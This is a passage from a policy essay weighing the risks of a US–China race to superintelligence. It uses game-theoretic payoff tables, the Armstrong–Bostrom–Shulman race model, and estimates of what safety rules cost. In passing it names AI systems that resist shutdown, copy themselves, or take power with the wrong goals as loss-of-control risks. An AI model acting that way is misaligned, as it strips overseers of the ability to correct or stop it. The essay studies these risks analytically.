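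The first danger is war. Nuclear powers rarely attack each other because the victim could retaliate. If an American superintelligence could take away that ability, China and Russia would see the project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping the United States would not answer a limited strike with all-out war.

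A country could avoid this danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, so there is no race to win.
- The country might keep its project secret. But a rival can monitor construction, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- The rival might expect to win the race itself. But then the race is very close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

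Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can no longer keep pace by stealing the work has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control, which they think is most likely during the kind of sudden leap that would bring dominance. They add that a system built to defeat a superpower would probably have to pursue goals on its own, and that methods for controlling weaker systems may not work on it.

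The third danger, a coup by the few people in charge of the AI, remains even if the system obeys them. An AI that could overpower China could also overpower the rest of the United States. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an obedient AI would refuse only if its developers had built it to put the constitution above its operators. Working out how to do that takes time and public debate, and a secret race allows neither. This danger counts against racing as a way to protect democracy.

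A country that wants to win has to get past all three dangers. If it has an 80 percent chance of getting past each, its chance of getting past all of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. (These figures are only an illustration.)

The step about war is probably the weakest. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

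If governments don't take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, they may not take it seriously enough to race for it either. Someone who says that China is desperate to get superintelligence first, but would calmly watch America get it, has to explain why China would race but not fight. Fear of nuclear retaliation is one possible explanation.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

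Advocates of racing can accept all of this and reply that the race will happen anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes the reasoning behind this reply as the view that we would like to stop, but if we do, somebody else will build transformative AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

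Katzke and Futerman think the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table gives our payoffs under three sets of assumptions, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma: the racing view | Trust dilemma: Katzke and Futerman | Trust dilemma: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
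|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| We race and the rival holds back | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| We hold back and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. In both trust dilemmas, racing gives a lower payoff than holding back if the rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman's own table describes a trust dilemma only if one reads the column player's payoff first.

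We can calculate how much trust is needed to cooperate. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, *p* has to be above a third. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever *p* is.

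This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections under a treaty could be far from perfect. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of such payoffs means much, whereas the required trust depends on their sizes. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2 in the second column, *p* would have to be above 50 percent.

Inspections may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman hoped. Drawing on research into why arms control is rare, they argue that it works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian technology, and when a country doesn't depend on that technology throughout its economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they thought a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This is harder to believe now than in 2024, because the companies closest to superintelligence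 now sell their models to the public, and an inspector would have to distinguish the next commercial product from a dangerous one. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make inspection harder still.

A more basic objection is that leaders act on the payoffs they think they face. A president who thinks that an AI takeover is a hoax, and that nobody would dare attack American data centres, will expect the payoffs in the first column. For that president the race is a prisoner's dilemma, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers. A trust dilemma requires both governments to believe in the dangers, and each to know that the other does.

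Research at RAND suggests that the prospects for cooperation depend heavily on which risks a model includes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. So evidence about loss of control could improve the chances of a treaty as much as better inspection equipment could.

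Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would choose to build. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It builds because 10 percent is less than 20. But if war and a coup at home added another 12 percentage points to the risk of building, the total would be 22 percent and stopping would be better. Stopping would also be better if a treaty cut the chance of China building to 5 percent, even if the risk of losing control stayed the same.

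### The case against racing

The first and last columns of the payoff table summarise the argument of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who start with the racing view and change three payoffs. They lower the payoff when both sides race, because a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit, and the payoff for racing alone, because being first may not bring dominance. They raise the payoff when neither side races, because cooperation has benefits of its own.

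Their case for the first change lists five catastrophic risks:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- People misuse an obedient AI to take power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival's AI project.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over decisions to AI because their competitors do, until they can't take them back.

Solving alignment would remove only the first risk. If each risk independently had a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14 percent, and solving alignment would reduce it to about 11 percent.

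They also think racing makes nuclear war more likely in other ways. AI might find hidden submarines and missiles, and governments that feared this would put their weapons on higher alert. Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to notice a false alarm or use a hotline.

Racing weakens the remedies too. Legislation, treaties and new institutions take time, and there is a limit to how much better AI can speed them up. If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

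Advocates of racing can answer that researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, and that powerful models can do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit. But it works only if companies use the new models for safety research, and competition gives them a strong incentive to use the models to build the next one instead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that case unrealistic, because one country's racing can persuade its rival to start. This is their main disagreement with people who think a race has begun and can't be stopped. China's record supports their view more for the central government than for companies such as DeepSeek.

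One alternative is deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, so nobody tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed such a system, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about it. If companies became good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, governments could carry out the threat only with missiles, and one might fire them at a data centre because of bad intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident about cooperation, which could begin with safety research. Rendall and colleagues note that a country can do some of this alone, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

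### The case for a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the same forecast to racing and to safety, and still concludes that America should hurry. He expects superintelligence soon, and expects the most dangerous stage to come when AI rapidly improves itself. A two-year lead over a rival would give a country time to slow down at that stage, but a two-month lead would not. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, for instance by delaying for six months or using much of its computing power for alignment research.

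He has little hope for a treaty before then. If a few months decide everything, either side could break the agreement with a secret crash programme and win before the other caught up. But once China could see that it was going to lose, America could offer to share the peaceful benefits and stay out of China's affairs in return for China accepting safety rules.

So short timelines can support speed and caution together, with speed first to build the lead and caution later to spend it. For the plan to work, several things have to be true:

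- **The lead is long and stays long.** Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could easily steal the key methods from American companies. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about seven months in August 2026, well short of two years.
- **Going faster lengthens the lead.** If China speeds up in response, both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner with the same gap between them.
- **The rival doesn't attack.** Aschenbrenner expects very strong incentives to strike first.
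- **Extra time makes the AI safer.** Six more months are worth little if nobody knows what to do with them.
- **The leader actually slows down.** Somebody has to decide that the dangerous stage has arrived, while competitors at home and abroad are still moving.
- **The winner can be trusted.** Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside America.

Of the conditions, slowing down is the one a speaker can do most to meet in advance, by saying at what stage they would slow down and for how many months. Amodei has partly done this. The Trump administration hasn't, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Without such a commitment, the plan may turn out to be an ordinary race, because there will always be a reason to keep the lead for one more month.

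Some arguments for speed don't depend on having a lead. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greater danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI, when governments can't tell how strong their rivals are. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. If the uncertainty is the main danger, shortening that period is an advantage. But this argument holds only if AGI makes the balance of power clearer, and AGI might make it less clear.

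### What a formal model shows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can catch up by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

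A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The second team can overtake by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's level, and would then get about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *Δ*/*e*, or to 1 if *Δ*/*e* is higher than 1.

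With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40 percent. The model gives some support both to Aschenbrenner, who wants a longer lead, and to his critics, who want less hostility. But a policy that increases both the lead and the enmity by 50 percent leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. The more capable team wins in every case, so the competition affects only how dangerous its AI is.

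The model's strangest result is that information can be harmful. The next table uses the formulas from the paper with *μ* = 1.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. Teams take more risks when they know they are weak or a rival is close behind. A treaty that revealed to each country exactly how advanced the other was could therefore make things worse if it failed to stop the race. An inspection that showed only whether both had stopped would avoid this problem.

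In this simplified model, teams choose their level of safety once, can't make agreements, and all feel the same enmity. It describes what happens when nobody can make a believable promise, so it can't show whether a treaty is possible. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that trust, joint projects and mergers between teams would usually reduce the danger.

### Dividing a one-year lead

The model doesn't cover how a country should use a lead over time, but a simple example with invented numbers can illustrate the choice. Suppose that a country is 12 months ahead. With no extra testing, it has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and every three months of testing halves that chance. Estimates of a lead can be wrong, so the rival has a 2 percent chance of finishing first even if the country does no extra testing. Every three months of testing doubles that chance.

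| Months spent testing | Months of lead left | Chance of losing control, if first | Chance the rival is first | Chance of either | Chance of either, if the risk of losing control starts at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20% | 2% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 10% | 4% | 14% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 6 | 5% | 8% | 13% | 8.1% |
| 9 | 3 | 2.5% | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| 12 | 0 | 1.25% | 32% | 33% | 32% |

If losing control and the rival finishing first are equally bad, the best plan is to spend about five months on testing and keep the other seven. Spending none of that time on testing, or all of it, is much worse. If the rival finishing first is only half as bad as losing control, the country should test for a month or two longer.

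The last column starts with a 0.25 percent risk, which a speaker in an earlier example had to assume in order to fear the rival but not the machine. Someone who believes the risk is that small should spend none of the lead on testing, so they can't consistently want a long lead *for safety's sake*.

The length of the lead matters too. With a lead of seven months instead of twelve, the best plan is to spend two or three months on testing, and the chance of either bad outcome rises from about 12 percent to 21 percent. This is the strongest point in Aschenbrenner's favour. But if testing were less effective and took 12 months to halve the risk, even the best division of a one-year lead would reduce the total risk only from 22 percent to 20 percent.

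### What safety rules cost

Opponents of safety rules often say that America must not lose any of its lead in AI. In November 2025, Scott Alexander tried to calculate in Astral Codex Ten how much of that lead the rules would take away. He estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years.

He then looks at that year's main safety bills, which mostly required the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that the tests might cost a company $25 million. Training a model like GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1 percent. People who worked at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more, and suggested 1 percent overall.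 He allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. With that 2 percent added, America could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's instead of 10 times.

If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, and each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, then reducing the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens the lead by three to six days.

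Selling chips to China would reduce America's lead far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Large legal sales could cut that ratio to about 2, which by the same conversion is a lead of only four to seven months.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that a company can't separate safety work from its other work. Evaluators need meetings, approvals and schedule changes, which slow everybody down. Alexander's 1 percent already includes some allowance for delay, but it comes from a few conversations, so it could easily be too low. If these delays slowed a company's work by 5 percent, it would lose about 18 days a year. That is several times his figure, but still much less than the time lost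 through the chip sales.

Small costs can also add up. Alexander considers the possibility of ten rules that each cost 10 percent, which together would cut the tenfold advantage to about 3.9 and use up five to ten months of the lead. He agrees that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially could one day matter to the race. He also distinguishes rules for the few companies that train the largest models from rules for everyone who uses AI. The second kind, such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, might discourage thousands of small firms from using AI, and a lead in computing power wouldn't make up for that.

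Alexander's 2 percent estimate covers only the bills of 2025, so it can't be applied to the slowdowns proposed in 2026. A six-month pause for safety reasons sets a company back the full six months, and supporters of a slowdown have to defend that delay directly.

Some safety rules might even lengthen the US lead over China. California's SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which helps guard against both Chinese spies and escaping AI.

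### Policies under three timelines

If superintelligence arrives three years after AGI, as assumed earlier, the combined forecast implies a 23 percent chance that it arrives by the end of 2030, a 34 percent chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2040, and a 43 percent chance that it arrives later or never. The table below calls these short, medium and long timelines. Its judgements are debatable, but each one uses the same forecast for China and for safety.

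| Policy | Short (23%) | Medium (34%) | Long (43%) | Worth having under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Strong case, because the delay comes when it matters most | Useful until China makes enough chips of its own | Weak case, because lost sales may outweigh the delay | No |
| Security against theft of models | Urgent, because one theft could end the lead | Useful | Useful against ordinary spies and criminals | Yes |
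| Testing and incident reports | Urgent, including before companies use a model internally | Useful | Useful against hacking and biological weapons, if cheap | Yes |
| Public spending on data centres | Many would open too late, and the rest would speed up the dangerous stage | Strongest case, if safety work keeps pace | Only as an ordinary investment | No |
| Public spending on safety research | Urgent | Useful, with more time to pay off | Useful but less urgent | Yes |
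| A verified pause | Most needed, but hardest to negotiate in time | Best chance of success | No need yet | No, but research on verification is |

Two of the entries depend on China's progress with chips. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on computing power from about 2035, and probably to overtake America after that. Export controls would therefore lose much of their value partway through the medium timeline. If both countries paused the training of new models but China kept improving its chip factories, China would be in a stronger position when the pause ended. A fair treaty would have to limit the factories too or compensate America in some other way.

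Under the long timeline, AI might resemble earlier technologies that spread everywhere. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison became rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. A government that expects AI to spread this way has no reason to treat a small Chinese lead as a disaster. It still has good reasons to stop criminals from stealing models or using them to attack hospitals.

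*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends other measures that don't depend on when AGI arrives. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI, whatever course AGI takes. The case for an incident channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't depend on the date either, because the channel costs little and could prevent a war under any of the three timelines.

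A policy can be worthwhile overall even if it isn't useful under every timeline. Suppose that chip controls do 10 points of good under a short timeline and 3 under a medium one, but do 3 points of harm under a long one. Someone who uses the probabilities in the table would value them at 0.23 × 10 + 0.34 × 3 − 0.43 × 3, or about 2 points. Someone who gives the three timelines 5, 25 and 70 percent would get about −0.9 and should oppose the controls. Both people are being reasonable, but the first would be inconsistent if they used a 23 percent chance of a short timeline to justify chip controls and then a 5 percent chance to reject compulsory tests.

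### Staying consistent

Before using a forecast to argue for more data centres, a speaker can ask whether they would accept the same forecast from someone arguing for safety tests, and vice versa. This is the easiest check for consistency. If they think superintelligence is five years away when discussing one policy and fifty when discussing the other, something besides the evidence is affecting their estimate.

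Swapping also works for arguments that don't mention dates. Alexander describes people who say that chip controls help China by forcing its researchers to become more efficient. He asks them whether America should pass very strict safety rules to make its own researchers more efficient too. They then go back to saying that having fewer chips is bad. Other people want to sell chips to China so that a large American lead doesn't frighten it into working harder. They can't consistently oppose safety rules because the rules would shrink that lead.

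Safety advocates can do the same exercise. Someone who dismisses reports of Chinese progress as company hype should check whether they believed similar announcements from OpenAI.

It also helps to write down in advance what would change each estimate. An independent finding that models could copy themselves and resist shutdown might raise P(loss|S). A Chinese model that led every major test for six months might raise P(rival first|S). A sudden jump in how fast AI improves itself should raise P(S), and therefore the probability of both dangers. If the speaker later mentions the jump only when discussing China, anyone can use the list to spot the omission.

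Finally, a speaker can publish one set of numbers and use it everywhere. The four probabilities at the start of this section would be enough. A speaker who is unsure can give ranges instead, provided they don't quote the top to one audience and the bottom to another.

Ruth Calder could have published these numbers in January, when she asked for data centres, and still voted against the testing bill in May. But instead of calling superintelligence science fiction, she would have had to argue that the tests wouldn't work, that they would shrink the lead too much, or that a 4.6 percent chance of losing control was worth accepting.
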